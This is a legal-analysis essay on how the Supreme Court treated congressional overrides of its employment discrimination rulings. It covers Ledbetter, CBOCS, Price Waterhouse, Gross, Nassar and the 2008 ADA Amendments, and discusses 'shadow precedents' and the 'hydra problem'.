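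Ledbetter lost by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co., Inc.* (2007) rests on the need to prove intent. An employee who alleges deliberate discrimination must identify an act done with discriminatory intent within the 180-day charging period. Ledbetter did not claim that whoever issued her last paychecks, or refused her a raise in 1998, meant to discriminate. She argued that the checks were too small because of what supervisors had done earlier. Alito saw these as only the lingering effects of old decisions, as in *Evans*, *Ricks* and *Lorance*, and said she should have challenged each decision when Goodyear made it.

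He also had practical reasons. Evidence of intent fades, and the supervisor whom Ledbetter mainly blamed had died before the trial. He thought her theory would let an employee challenge a 20-year-old pay decision even if she had known all about it from the start. He also pointed out that Ledbetter had given up a claim under the Equal Pay Act, which requires neither a charge to the EEOC nor proof of intent.

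Ledbetter's best precedent was *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). North Carolina's agricultural extension service had once run separate white and black branches and paid the black employees less. It merged the branches in 1965, but part of the pay gap remained, and the Court held that each smaller paycheck was a new violation. Alito answered that the service had used a discriminatory pay structure, whereas nobody had shown that Goodyear adopted its system in order to discriminate. Quoting *Lorance*, he wrote that no new violation occurs when an employer pays people under a system that is "facially nondiscriminatory and neutrally applied".

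Alito addressed the override in a footnote, describing it as covering "the specific situation involved in that case". He stressed that the Act referred to expanding the civil rights laws and that this amendment applied only to seniority systems. He added that Congress had left *Evans* and *Ricks* in place, and that they were enough to decide the case without *Lorance*.

That last point is the best of the three. Congress had overridden the latest decision in a line and left the earlier ones alone, and *Evans* resembles Ledbetter's case because an old act of discrimination reduced later pay in both. But *Evans* and *Ricks* are not enough on their own to set *Bazemore* aside. When the employees in *Bazemore* sued, the extension service had long since merged its branches and, as Widiss points out, its pay structure was no longer discriminatory on its face. Alito found some help in *Bazemore*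 itself, where Justice William Brennan had written that the current salaries were unlawful if they merely continued the old structure. But Alito relied on *Lorance* for the test that distinguished Goodyear from the extension service. Congress had declared that distinction irrelevant for seniority systems, and Alito did not respond to the sponsors' warning against using *Lorance* elsewhere.

### Ginsburg's dissent and the 1990 report

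Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had chosen the wrong precedents. A worker knows at once that she has been fired or refused a promotion, but she may not know what her colleagues earn, and a small initial pay gap may not seem worth a lawsuit. Ledbetter's salary had started level with the men's and fallen 15 to 40 percent behind through a series of evaluations and percentage raises. Ginsburg compared this to a hostile work environment, which builds up through repeated acts. The Court had held in *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002) that an employee can challenge the whole course of harassment if one contributing act falls within the filing period. Ginsburg also read *Bazemore* literally and concluded that Goodyear discriminated again each time it paid Ledbetter less than a similarly placed man.

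She argued that Congress had sided with the *Lorance* dissenters and that the decision was no longer effective. She cited the sponsors' memorandum, which supports her. She also cited a 1990 Senate committee report as evidence that Congress had meant to make the *Bazemore* rule general, treating the 1990 bill as the same in all material respects as the 1991 Act.

Widiss agrees with Ginsburg about *Lorance* but finds this use of the report "rather puzzling". The committee discussed *Bazemore* while explaining the 1990 bill's broad clause about any practice applied to someone's disadvantage. The 1991 Act has only the sentence on seniority systems. The report therefore shows what an earlier and broader bill would have done, but it cannot show that the enacted text extended *Bazemore* to all pay claims. It does not justify the majority's reliance on *Lorance* either. Widiss accepts that even if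 the Court had set *Lorance* aside, it might have preferred *Evans* and *Ricks* to *Bazemore* and *Morgan* and ruled for Goodyear.

### The 2009 Act and claims outside pay

Ginsburg closed by asking for another override. She compared the moment to 1991 and said, "Today, the ball again lies in Congress' court" (reported in Law Journal Newsletters, 2007). The House passed a bill in July 2007, but a Senate filibuster stopped it in April 2008. The Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act became law in January 2009.

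The drafters of the 2009 Act copied the pattern of the seniority override. Under the Act, an unlawful practice occurs when an employer adopts a discriminatory "compensation decision or other practice", when a person becomes subject to it, and when it affects her, including each time the employer pays her. An employee can thus file a charge after any paycheck that an old discriminatory decision has reduced, though she can recover back pay for no more than two years before the charge. Congress applied the Act to age and disability claims as well, and made it retroactive to the day before the *Ledbetter* ruling. It also stated in its findings that the ruling was contrary to what it had intended, a kind of statement it had been unable to agree on in 1991.

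All of this concerns pay. While the earlier bill was stalled, Widiss repeated a warning Kathryn Eidmann had made in the *Yale Law Journal* that an override limited to pay might leave *Ledbetter* in force for everything else.

Courts have limited the Act to pay. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in 2010 that the Act did not help an accountant whose firm had refused to make him a partner, even though partners earn more. In 2011 the Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, who later joined the Supreme Court, held that the Act covers unequal pay for equal work and did not save a late complaint about transfers to lower-paid jobs. So the stricter rule still governs promotions and transfers. But this is weak evidence that *Ledbetter* survives as a shadow precedent, because a judge can take the same rule from *Ricks* and *Morgan*, which Congress has not overridden. A clearer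 test would be a case outside pay in which the judge had to rely on something found only in *Ledbetter*.

### Patterson and the retaliation claims it ended

The other override concerned section 1981, a statute from just after the Civil War that gives everyone the same right "to make and enforce contracts" as white citizens. A job is a contract, so the section bans racial discrimination in employment, and workers can sue under it without going through Title VII's filing procedures.

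In *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union* (1989), a black employee complained that her employer had harassed her and refused to promote her because of her race. The Court held that section 1981 did not cover her complaint. It read "make" in the statute as forming a contract and "enforce" as using the legal process, so neither word covered how an employer treated someone after hiring her. The Court also reasoned that a broader reading would let employees get around Title VII's conciliation procedures.

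Appeals courts soon concluded from *Patterson* that section 1981 no longer covered retaliation. The case was not about retaliation, but employers usually retaliate against people they have already hired. Several of these courts had previously allowed retaliation claims under section 1981, relying on *Sullivan v. Little Hunting Park* (1969). Paul Sullivan, who was white, had rented his house to a black man, T. R. Freeman, and assigned him a share that let him use a private park. The corporation running the park rejected Freeman, then expelled Sullivan for protesting. The Supreme Court let Sullivan sue under section 1982, a companion statute about property, which courts generally read the same way as section 1981.

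Congress overrode *Patterson* by defining the disputed phrase, "make and enforce contracts", to include "the making, performance, modification, and termination of contracts" and all the benefits and conditions of the contractual relationship. The definition does not mention retaliation.

### CBOCS v. Humphries

Hedrick Humphries, a black assistant manager at a Cracker Barrel restaurant, said the company fired him because of his race and because he had complained about the dismissal of a black colleague. He lost his Title VII claims by failing to pay filing fees on time, so his retaliation claim depended on section 1981.

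Humphries won by seven votes to two in the U.S. Supreme Court's *CBOCS West, Inc. v. Humphries* (2008). Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion reconstructed the law as it had stood before *Patterson*. *Sullivan* had allowed retaliation claims under section 1982, and courts read sections 1981 and 1982 alike. *Patterson* interrupted this, and Congress then removed *Patterson*. The company argued that Congress would have mentioned retaliation if it had wanted to cover it, as it had in Title VII and other statutes. Breyer replied that Congress had no need to, because "the new statutory language nullifying *Patterson*" restored a body of law that already included *Sullivan*. He therefore treated the override as cancellation, one of the three possible meanings of an override.

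Breyer supported the point with the House report, which listed retaliation among the claims the definition would cover and said the bill would "restore" them. He also cited a Senate report as "accompanying" the 1991 amendment, but it was the 1990 report on the vetoed bill. Ginsburg had used the same report in *Ledbetter*.

Even so, Breyer cited *Patterson* twice as good authority, once for the importance of following precedents that interpret statutes and once for the point that section 1981 and Title VII necessarily overlap.

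### Thomas and Easterbrook

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, began with the words of section 1981, which guarantee equality between the races. He reasoned that an employer who fires both black and white employees for complaining about racism treats the races the same, because he punishes them for what they did and not for their race. Thomas also noted that Congress usually bans retaliation in a separate provision, which would be unnecessary if a general ban on discrimination already covered it.

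He also denied that there was any settled law to go back to. In his view, *Sullivan* had only allowed a white landlord to sue over the violation of his black tenant's rights. The word "retaliation" does not appear in the opinion. The Supreme Court had never ruled on retaliation under section 1981, so he thought it odd to decide a new question in the name of precedent, and he would not treat agreement among lower courts as binding. This is a serious objection to Breyer's history, though the Court had already adopted the broader view of *Sullivan* in 2005, over Thomas's dissent.

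Frank Easterbrook, then chief judge of the Seventh Circuit, had also dissented when the case was before his court, and he had gone further by openly defending reliance on a shadow precedent. According to Widiss, he argued that legislation does not overrule the Supreme Court's decisions, so the override changed the result in *Patterson* but left its reasoning in force. Part of that reasoning was that courts should read section 1981 to limit its overlap with Title VII. He argued that allowing retaliation claims would increase the overlap, and that Congress had not clearly asked for that.

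His premise is correct but limited. In *Rivers*, the 1994 case about this override, the Supreme Court had treated *Patterson* as the correct reading of the old text. But *Rivers* concerned conduct before the 1991 Act. Congress can adopt for future conduct a reading that the Court has rejected for past conduct, and it can hardly do so if judges must keep applying the Court's reasons for rejecting it. Breyer answered the worry about overlap more directly. Congress had deliberately let the two statutes overlap for ordinary race discrimination, so he saw no reason to treat overlap as a problem only for retaliation.

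### Whether the two rulings conflict

The wording of the overrides explains only part of the difference. Congress wrote the *Lorance* override as a special rule for seniority systems and the *Patterson* override as a broad definition of words already in section 1981. A broad definition is better evidence that Congress wanted those words read differently. But the definition specifies which stages of a contract section 1981 covers, not whether punishing someone for a complaint counts as racial discrimination. Retaliation is arguably further from the text of the *Patterson* override than pay is from that of the *Lorance* override, since a biased pay decision and a biased seniority rule are at least the same kind of wrong.

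The legislative history is somewhat stronger for Humphries. The House report mentioned retaliation in explaining a definition that Congress enacted word for word, whereas Congress dropped the broad clause about time limits. Ledbetter did have the sponsors' memorandum, which was about the text that passed. The purposes clause cannot distinguish the cases. If "expanding" meant that Congress had accepted the reasoning of *Lorance*, it meant the same for *Patterson*, yet Breyer gave the word no such effect.

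Earlier case law best reconciles the two results. Overriding *Patterson* let the appeals courts return to an answer they had already agreed on, while overriding *Lorance* still left the Court with *Evans* and *Ricks* on one side and *Bazemore* on the other. Cancelling both decisions could therefore have led to a win for Humphries and a loss for Ledbetter.

That would reconcile the outcomes, but the Court did not reach them by cancelling both decisions, and the two opinions conflict on the effect of an override. If Breyer's approach in *CBOCS* had governed *Ledbetter*, Alito could not have borrowed his test from *Lorance*. If Alito's approach had governed *CBOCS*, the Court would have observed that Congress had amended section 1981 only to cover conduct after hiring, and Easterbrook's argument would have been hard to reject.

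Six of the nine justices voted consistently in the two cases. The four dissenters in *Ledbetter* were all in the *CBOCS* majority, and Scalia and Thomas took the narrow view both times. Chief Justice John Roberts, Kennedy and Alito joined both majorities, and none of them wrote separately in *CBOCS* to explain why. They may have cared more about retaliation than about overrides. Dorf on Law's *Retaliation* (2008) notes that on the day *CBOCS* was decided, Alito also wrote a majority opinion that allowed federal employees to sue for retaliation under the age discrimination statute. That case did not involve the 1991 overrides, and Roberts dissented. Breyer did not cite *Ledbetter* in *CBOCS*, so lower courts had two recent rulings on the same Act and no guidance on which to follow.

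## Proof of motive across several discrimination statutes after Price Waterhouse

In 1991, Congress overrode part of *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* by changing what an employee must prove about the employer's motive under Title VII. It did not amend the same phrase, "because of", in the age and disability discrimination statutes. Judges disagreed for 18 years over whether to apply the overridden reading or the new Title VII standard to those statutes, until the Supreme Court adopted a third reading.

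### One dismissal, three tests

In a hypothetical example, a firm dismisses Ruth, its 58-year-old payroll manager, after she pays the staff late three times. Her director has also said he wants her out because a woman should not run the office. Lawyers call this a mixed-motive case because the lawful reason and the forbidden one are both real. In a pretext case, by contrast, the employer invents a lawful reason to hide the forbidden one.

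Ann Hopkins's mixed-motive case reached the Supreme Court. In 1982 she was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, and she had helped it win a $25 million government contract. The partners had genuine complaints about how harshly she treated staff. But the partner who told her why her candidacy was on hold also advised her to "walk more femininely" and to wear make-up and jewelry.

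In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, six justices agreed that once an employee shows that her sex played a large enough part in a decision, the employer must prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. They disagreed about what "because of" means. Brennan (1989), writing for four of them, said that sex must be irrelevant when the employer decides. He rejected reading the phrase as "but-for" causation, under which a reason counts as a cause only if the outcome would have been different without it. He pointed out that if two forces push an object and either alone would have moved it, neither is a but-for cause, even though something plainly moved the object. He allowed the employer its defense because Title VII leaves employers free to decide on any lawful ground.

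Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cast one of the other votes, and lower courts generally treated her narrower opinion as the holding. O'Connor argued in *Price Waterhouse v. Ann B. Hopkins* (1989) that "because of" does mean but-for causation, but she worried that an employee can rarely prove what a biased employer would have done without the bias. She borrowed a solution from accident law, where someone who carelessly sets a fire that merges with another must prove that their fire did not cause the damage. Under her test, if Ruth has direct evidence, such as the director's remark, that her sex was a "substantial factor", the firm must prove that it would have dismissed her for the late payments alone. A firm that proves this is not liable at all.

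The 1991 Act took away that complete defense. Ruth now wins under Title VII if her sex was "a motivating factor", even if the firm also had other motives. If the firm proves that it would have dismissed her anyway, the court can still declare that it broke the law, order it to change its practices and make it pay her legal fees. But the court cannot award her damages or order the firm to rehire her.

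Justice Anthony Kennedy's dissent in *Price Waterhouse* proposed the plain but-for test, which leaves the whole burden of proof on the employee. Ruth would have to prove that the firm would have kept her if she had been a man. Her sex would not have to be the only reason. If the firm would have forgiven a man for the same late payments, then her sex and the late payments are both but-for causes of her dismissal.

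Assuming that Ruth has direct evidence, the three tests give these results:

| What the jury believes | O'Connor's test | The 1991 Act | But-for test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm would have kept a man | Ruth wins in full | Ruth wins in full | Ruth wins in full |
| It cannot tell what the firm would have done | Ruth wins in full | Ruth wins in full | Ruth loses |
| The firm would have dismissed a man too | Ruth loses | Ruth wins, but without damages or her job | Ruth loses |

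O'Connor and Kennedy agreed on what violates the law but disagreed on who bears the burden of proof. The burden matters a good deal because nobody can observe what a firm would have done with different motives, and juries will often be unsure.

### "Because of" outside the amended clause

If the director had objected to Ruth's age instead, her claim would fall under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which forbids dismissing someone "because of such individual's age". The disability statute, as it then stood, also used "because of". Title VII's separate retaliation clause forbids punishing an employee "because" she has complained about discrimination. The 1991 clause on motivating factors lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin, but not age, disability or complaints.

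A House committee anticipated this difficulty and, in its report, asked courts to interpret "other laws modeled after Title VII" consistently with Title VII as amended. But its only example concerned disparate impact, where a practice harms a group whether or not the employer intended to discriminate. The Senate sponsors' memorandum did not discuss the *Price Waterhouse* override. The report is good evidence that one committee wanted uniform law, but weaker evidence that Congress had thought about motive in age cases.

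Widiss found that courts almost always kept the 1989 test for retaliation claims, as they did for age claims. They divided on disability claims. In 2000 the Second Circuit borrowed the 1991 test for a disability claim, reasoning that nothing in either statute suggested that Congress wanted different standards of causation. Six years later the same court suggested that *Price Waterhouse* governed such claims, without citing its earlier decision. In a case about retaliation for an age complaint, the Eleventh Circuit drew the usual inference that Congress had deliberately left the age statute out of the section containing the new test, because the 1991 Act mentions that statute in other sections.

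Congress's failure to mention retaliation in the new clause proves little, since the Third Circuit's judges drew two opposite inferences from it in *Woodson v. Scott Paper Co.* (1997). Scott Paper had dismissed James Woodson after ranking its staff. A jury rejected his claim of race discrimination but decided that the company had retaliated against him for filing discrimination complaints. The trial judge had told the jury that retaliation need only have been a motivating factor.

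The judges considered two explanations for why the new clause does not mention retaliation. Congress may have left it out deliberately, since the 1991 Act's section on damages refers to it expressly. Or Congress may have known that courts habitually borrow the rules for discrimination cases when they decide retaliation cases, and expected them to borrow the new rule too. The judges admitted that the second explanation gave them pause, but they rejected it because the legislative history never discussed retaliation under the new clause, and they would not depart from the plain text without a clear sign from Congress. They also noted that the consistency sought in the House report was between different statutes, which need not mean consistency between two clauses of the same statute.

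An Arizona court had found a textual argument for the opposite result. The 1991 clause defines when an employee has established "an unlawful employment practice", and the retaliation clause appears under the heading "other unlawful employment practices". The Third Circuit answered that the 1991 definition applies only where Title VII does not provide otherwise, and that the retaliation clause provides its own standard.

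In *Woodson*, the court sent the case back for a new trial under its own circuit's rule for pretext cases, which requires the forbidden motive to have had a "determinative effect". It had held in 1993 that *Price Waterhouse* did not change that rule. Widiss describes *Woodson* as following *Price Waterhouse* as a shadow precedent, which is not quite accurate. The case is better evidence of how courts limit an override than of how they keep using the overridden decision.

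### Wards Cove and age claims

The 1991 Act also overrode *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), a disparate impact case. The Supreme Court had required employees to identify the particular practice that caused a statistical imbalance and to disprove the employer's business justification for that practice. Congress amended Title VII so that the employer must prove that the practice is necessary for the business, but again made no matching change to the age statute.

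In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), police officers in Mississippi complained that a pay plan gave proportionally larger raises to newer officers, who tended to be younger. The Supreme Court held that the age statute allows disparate impact claims. But it said that the 1991 amendments did not "speak to the subject of age discrimination", so it continued to apply *Wards Cove*, now a shadow precedent, to age claims. The officers lost, partly because they had challenged the pay plan in general rather than a specific practice within it.

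Three years after *Smith*, the Court narrowed that decision's reliance on *Wards Cove* in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008). A federal contractor had scored its employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills before layoffs. Of the 31 salaried employees it laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old. The age statute excuses an employer that acts on "reasonable factors other than age", and the Court held that the employer must prove this excuse. According to Widiss, the Court now said that *Smith* had taken from *Wards Cove* only the duty to identify a particular practice. Older workers thus escaped the heavier of the two burdens because of a clause in their own statute rather than the override.

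Disparate impact claims have since become harder to bring for other reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Bolster Age Bias Shields in Hiring* (2025) reports that the Trump administration has ordered the federal agencies that enforce civil rights laws not to use the disparate impact theory. The House bill it covers would let job applicants aged 40 or over rely on that theory.

### Gross v. FBL Financial Services

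Jack Gross had worked for the insurer FBL since 1971. In 2003, when he was 54, the company moved him to a new position and gave many of his duties to a woman in her early forties whom he had supervised. The trial judge told the jury to find for Gross if age had played a part in the decision, unless FBL proved that it would have demoted him regardless of his age. The jury awarded him $46,945. The Eighth Circuit ordered a new trial because O'Connor's test required direct evidence of bias and Gross had none.

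The Supreme Court took *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009) to decide Gross's question of whether an age claim needs direct evidence. In its brief, FBL asked instead whether *Price Waterhouse* should apply to age claims at all. The Court decided FBL's question by five votes to four and left Gross's unanswered. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion requires the employee to prove that age was the but-for cause of the decision, and that burden never shifts to the employer.

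Thomas first noted that Congress had "neglected" to add the motivating-factor clause to the age statute, although the 1991 Act amended that statute in other ways. He presumed that the omission was intentional, citing *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil* (1991). The Court had held there that Title VII did not protect Americans working abroad, in part because Congress had extended the age statute, but not Title VII, to cover them. The citation was awkward because Congress overrode that decision in the same 1991 Act.

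Even if the omission was intentional, it shows only that the new clause does not apply to age claims. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, was willing to accept that, and argued that the Court should then have returned to its own reading of "because of" in *Price Waterhouse*, since Congress had copied the age statute's substantive provisions from Title VII. Every appeals court to consider the question had applied *Price Waterhouse* to age claims, as Kennedy's dissent in that case had assumed they would.

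Thomas gave several reasons for not applying the 1989 test to age claims. The Court had never done so before, and it had not always read the age statute and Title VII alike. In 2004 it had held that the age statute protects older workers from discrimination in favor of the young but not the reverse, although Title VII protects people of every race and both sexes. Dictionaries define "because of" as "by reason of", which Thomas took to mean but-for causation. He also doubted that the Court would decide *Price Waterhouse* the same way again, and added that trial judges had struggled to explain its shifting burden to juries.

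The last of these reasons fits poorly with the result. Congress had kept a shifting burden for Title VII, so trial judges must still explain one, and in a case with both age and sex claims they must now explain two standards to the same jury. The dictionary argument is better. Stevens replied that "by reason of" does not mean "solely by reason of", but Thomas had not required age to be the sole reason. Stevens also overstated when he wrote that the Court had rejected the but-for standard in 1989. Brennan's four-justice plurality had rejected it as the meaning of "because of", but O'Connor and the three dissenters had accepted that meaning.

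The two sides also disagreed about *Smith v. City of Jackson*. Stevens argued that if *Wards Cove* still applied to age claims after Congress had flatly repudiated it, *Price Waterhouse* had an even stronger claim to apply, because Congress had endorsed part of it. Thomas answered in a footnote that the endorsement supported his own reading. If employees could already sue over a motivating factor, he reasoned, Congress needed only to remove the employer's complete defense, so its decision to write out the motivating-factor rule as well showed that the rule was new. But Congress had an obvious reason to write out the rule even if it thought Brennan had read the old law correctly, because Brennan spoke for only four justices and lower courts were following O'Connor's stricter version.

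Four years apart, the Court drew opposite conclusions from Congress's failure to amend the age statute in the same Act. In *Smith*, it took the omission to mean that the old reading of Title VII still applied to age claims, but in *Gross* it treated the omission as evidence that the old reading did not apply to them.

### The hydra problem

Stevens wanted the Court to follow a shadow precedent. Under his approach, Ruth's firm could have defeated an age claim by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway, a defense Congress had abolished for Title VII. A court that follows a shadow precedent gives the override too little effect, but its reasoning still comes from an earlier decision, and lawyers can predict the result.

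The majority in *Gross* instead treated the override, an amendment to Title VII, as a reason why decisions about Title VII no longer controlled the age statute. This allowed it to interpret "because of" afresh. Its reading was close to the one in Kennedy's 1989 dissent, and two of the three 1989 dissenters, Kennedy and Antonin Scalia, were in the *Gross* majority. The decision left older workers with mixed-motive claims worse off than they had been before Congress amended Title VII to help victims of discrimination.

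Widiss later named this the "hydra problem", after the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off. Congress had overridden the Court's reading of one statute, and the Court then adopted a new reading of several others. She considers this worse than ordinary reliance on a shadow precedent, because the Court also avoided the constraint of its own precedents. In *Communication Breakdown* she argues that the Court's underlying assumption, that Congress would have amended every similar statute at once if it had wanted the same rule everywhere, does not reflect the institutional realities within which Congress operates.

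Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in a separate dissent that it was neither unfair nor impractical to hold an employer liable when a forbidden motive plays a role. Thomas replied that Congress had adopted that policy in Title VII but not in the age statute, and that courts must give effect to the difference. His reply would be stronger if Congress had written the two statutes together in different words. The original bans use the same words, and the statutes came to differ only because, in Congress's view, the Court had misread Title VII and had not yet misread the age statute.

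The law professor James Brudney agrees with Widiss about *Gross* but thinks her remedy, a presumption in favor of the meaning Congress endorsed, still trusts judges too much. He argues that an override shows Congress no longer regards the Court as a faithful interpreter of the statute. He therefore wants judges to rely less on dictionaries and canons of construction, which often produced the overridden decision, and more on what Congress said about its disagreement, especially in committee reports. He thinks the risk that these reports misrepresent Congress is small and easy to control.

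Brudney's method would have helped Gross, because the House committee asked for consistency across statutes in its report. It would have helped Woodson less, because the report does not cover retaliation under the new clause. Judges sympathetic to an override can also misread its history, as Ginsburg and Breyer did when they relied on the report on the vetoed 1990 bill.

### Retaliation, contracts and federal employees

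The Court extended *Gross* to retaliation in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). Naiel Nassar, a doctor of Middle Eastern descent, had complained that a supervisor was biased against him. He said that another university official then blocked his job at an affiliated hospital in retaliation. In *Brief for Respondent*, his lawyers, Kirkpatrick, Zieve and colleagues, asked whether an employee should win by proving that the employer acted partly to retaliate, unless the employer proves that it would have acted the same way anyway. This test is nearly the same as the one in *Price Waterhouse*.

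The Court voted five to four to require but-for causation. Kennedy, who had dissented in *Price Waterhouse*, wrote the majority opinion. He reasoned that the motivating-factor clause did not cover retaliation because Congress had put it in Title VII's section on discrimination and had not mentioned retaliation there. The Third Circuit had accepted the same inference, with some hesitation, in *Woodson*. Nassar argued that retaliation for a complaint about race is itself a form of race discrimination, as the Court had held in *CBOCS* and other cases. Kennedy replied that those cases concerned broadly worded statutes, whereas Title VII has a separate, detailed clause on retaliation.

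He also worried about the number of retaliation claims. Charges filed with the EEOC had nearly doubled in 15 years, to more than 31,000 in 2012, and he feared that an employee who expected dismissal might make a false complaint of discrimination and then sue for retaliation once dismissed. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, accused the majority of wanting to reduce retaliation claims and asked Congress to override the Court again. If Ruth complains about the director's remark and the firm then dismisses her, a jury may have to apply the 1991 test to her sex discrimination claim and the but-for test to her retaliation claim, under the same statute and on the same evidence.

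*Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) applied the but-for test to section 1981, the post-Civil War statute on contracts. A television company owned by the black entrepreneur Byron Allen alleged that Comcast had refused to carry its channels because of race. The Ninth Circuit would have let the claim go forward if race had played any role in the refusal, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that when Congress overrode *Patterson* in the 1991 Act, it amended section 1981 without mentioning motivating factors. He also relied on the original statute. Section 1981 does not use the words "because of", but it promises the same right as white citizens have, which invites a comparison with what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white. Gorsuch added that but-for causation was the ordinary rule for civil wrongs when Congress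 passed the statute in 1866. *Comcast* would probably have come out the same way without the 1991 Act, so it is a weaker example of the hydra problem than *Gross* or *Nassar*.

Two weeks later the Court ruled for an older worker in *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020). Noris Babb, a pharmacist at a veterans' hospital in Florida, sued under a separate part of the age statute that covers federal employees. It requires the government to make personnel decisions "free from any discrimination based on age". Justice Samuel Alito, writing for eight justices, held that this wording forbids age discrimination in the decision process, even if it does not change the result. For example, suppose an agency scores two candidates for promotion, and the younger one gets 90 points while the older one earns 85 and then loses five because of her age. The agency has discriminated against the older candidate even though she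 would have lost anyway.

Such an employee can get a court order on how the government must act in future. To get reinstatement or back pay, she must prove that age was a but-for cause of the outcome. *Babb* gives federal workers something close to the 1991 Act's arrangement of liability with reduced remedies. Congress never extended that arrangement to them, and the Court based its result on the wording of the clause that covers federal workers. If Ruth worked for a federal agency, she could win an age claim that she would lose against a private firm.

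In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court applied the but-for reading to Title VII's ban on sex discrimination, where the dispute had started. Gorsuch cited *Nassar* in saying that "because of" in that ban refers to but-for causation, and he described the 1991 clause as a more lenient standard that employees can also use. The employees in *Bostock* still won, because an event can have several but-for causes. But the Court now treats the 1991 test as an addition to Title VII's original words, and no longer gives those words the meaning that Brennan thought obvious.

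Lower courts had meanwhile applied *Gross* to claims other than age discrimination. The Seventh Circuit adopted the but-for test for disability claims in 2010. The Second Circuit had borrowed the 1991 standard for such claims in 2000 but gave it up in 2019. *Communication Breakdown* points out a further problem for state courts. Many state laws modeled on the federal ones list age alongside race and sex in a single ban. A judge who follows federal law closely would have to give the same phrase two meanings, depending on which listed trait the employee relies on.

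### The bill to override Gross

Members of Congress have tried to override *Gross* since the year of the decision. In 2019, leading members of both parties sponsored a bill that the HR Policy Association, a group for large employers' personnel executives, expected to have a better chance than earlier ones. In *Bipartisan Age Discrimination Bill Introduced*, the association noted that the sponsors chaired three important committees. The House passed that bill in 2020 and a similar one in 2021, but the Senate passed neither.

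The sponsors reintroduced the bill on May 20, 2025. The new version would go beyond the standard that applied to age claims before 2009, although House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill Reintroduced to Protect Older Workers from Age Discrimination* (2025) describes it as a return to that standard. According to the committee Democrats' summary, *Protecting Older Workers Against Discrimination Act of 2025* (2025), an employer who proves that it would have acted the same way would still be liable, with reduced remedies. Under the *Price Waterhouse* test, which applied before *Gross*, such an employer would have won an age case outright. The bill would apply the 1991 arrangement to age, disability and retaliation claims, including those of federal employees.

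The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Protecting Older Workers Against Discrimination Act* (2025), does what the Court asked of Congress, but it has to list 13 sections of the federal code to correct one reading of a common phrase. The list omits Section 1981, so if the bill became law, a court that reasoned as Thomas did in *Gross* could infer that Congress had considered the effects of the but-for test everywhere and was content with *Comcast*.

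That question has not yet arisen. LegiScan's *Protecting Older Workers Against Discrimination Act* (2025) lists no action on the House bill after its referral to committee on the day of its introduction, and the LegiScan entry for the Senate bill also ends with referral to committee.

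## The definition of disability after the 2008 amendments

The overrides of 1978 and 1991 left room for dispute because Congress did not mention breastfeeding in the first and did not change the words "because of" in the age statute in the second. When Congress overrode two disability decisions in 2008, it named both in the new statute, expressly rejected their reasoning, and rewrote their rules. If courts follow overridden decisions only because Congress has been unclear, they should have stopped following these two at once. Most did, but ten years later some federal judges were still deciding cases as if Congress had never acted.

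### What Sutton and Toyota required

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects only people who have a disability, so an employee who cannot show that she has one usually loses before the court considers why her employer dismissed her. Congress defined a disability as a physical or mental impairment that "substantially limits" a major life activity, a record of such an impairment, or "being regarded as having such an impairment".

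*Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999) concerned twin sisters whom United had refused to hire as pilots because of their eyesight. Each had vision of 20/200 or worse without glasses and normal vision with them. The Supreme Court held that judges must assess an impairment together with whatever the person uses to correct it, so the sisters were not disabled. The same day, it ruled against a mechanic who took medication for high blood pressure and a driver with sight in only one eye. In the driver's case, it told judges to consider how the brain learns to compensate.

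The sisters also argued that United had regarded them as disabled. The Court answered that an employee must prove that her employer mistakenly believed she had an impairment that substantially limited a major life activity. Proving that the employer had turned her away because of her condition was not enough.

*Toyota v. Williams* (2002) made the ordinary definition stricter as well. A car worker with carpal tunnel syndrome had asked for changes to her duties. The Court held that judges should interpret the definition strictly, "to create a demanding standard". An impairment had to prevent or severely restrict activities central to most people's daily lives, and its impact had to be "permanent or long term".

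Under these rules, lower courts held that people with diabetes, epilepsy, cancer and multiple sclerosis were not disabled, often because their treatment worked.

### What Congress put in their place

The ADA Amendments Act of 2008 passed the House by 402 votes to 17 and the Senate unanimously. Feldblum, Barry and Benfer, in *The ADA Amendments Act of 2008*, describe the campaign behind it. Its supporters believed that Congress had given clear instructions in 1990 to cover a wide range of impairments, and that the Supreme Court had "barricaded the door". Congress adopted that view in the statute's findings, which makes the Act a restorative override, one that rejects a decision as contrary to what the legislature had meant. It kept the three-part definition but changed how courts must apply it:

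| | *Sutton* and *Toyota* | The 2008 Act |
|---|---|---|
| General approach | Strict | In favor of broad coverage |
| Treatment and aids | Courts take them into account | Courts ignore them, except ordinary glasses and contact lenses |
| Major life activities | Those of central importance to most people's daily lives | A long list that includes lifting, working and the functions of bodily systems |
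| "Regarded as" disabled | The employer believed that the impairment was substantially limiting | The employer acted because of a real or perceived impairment, however limiting it seemed |

The "regarded as" clause has one exception, for impairments that are "transitory and minor", and Congress defined transitory as lasting six months or less.

Suppose a warehouse dismisses Daniel the day after his manager learns that he has epilepsy. Medication has prevented his seizures for years. In 2005 a court would have assessed his epilepsy as controlled by medication and probably found no disability. To win under the "regarded as" clause, he would have had to prove that the manager thought his epilepsy substantially limited a major life activity, and the manager could have replied that he thought Daniel unsuited only to this job. Since the 2008 amendments took effect in 2009, courts must ignore the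 effects of the medication, and EEOC regulations treat epilepsy as virtually always limiting neurological function. Daniel does not need to prove that limitation unless he wants an accommodation. He can instead prove that the manager dismissed him because of his epilepsy, though he must still show that he was able to do the work.

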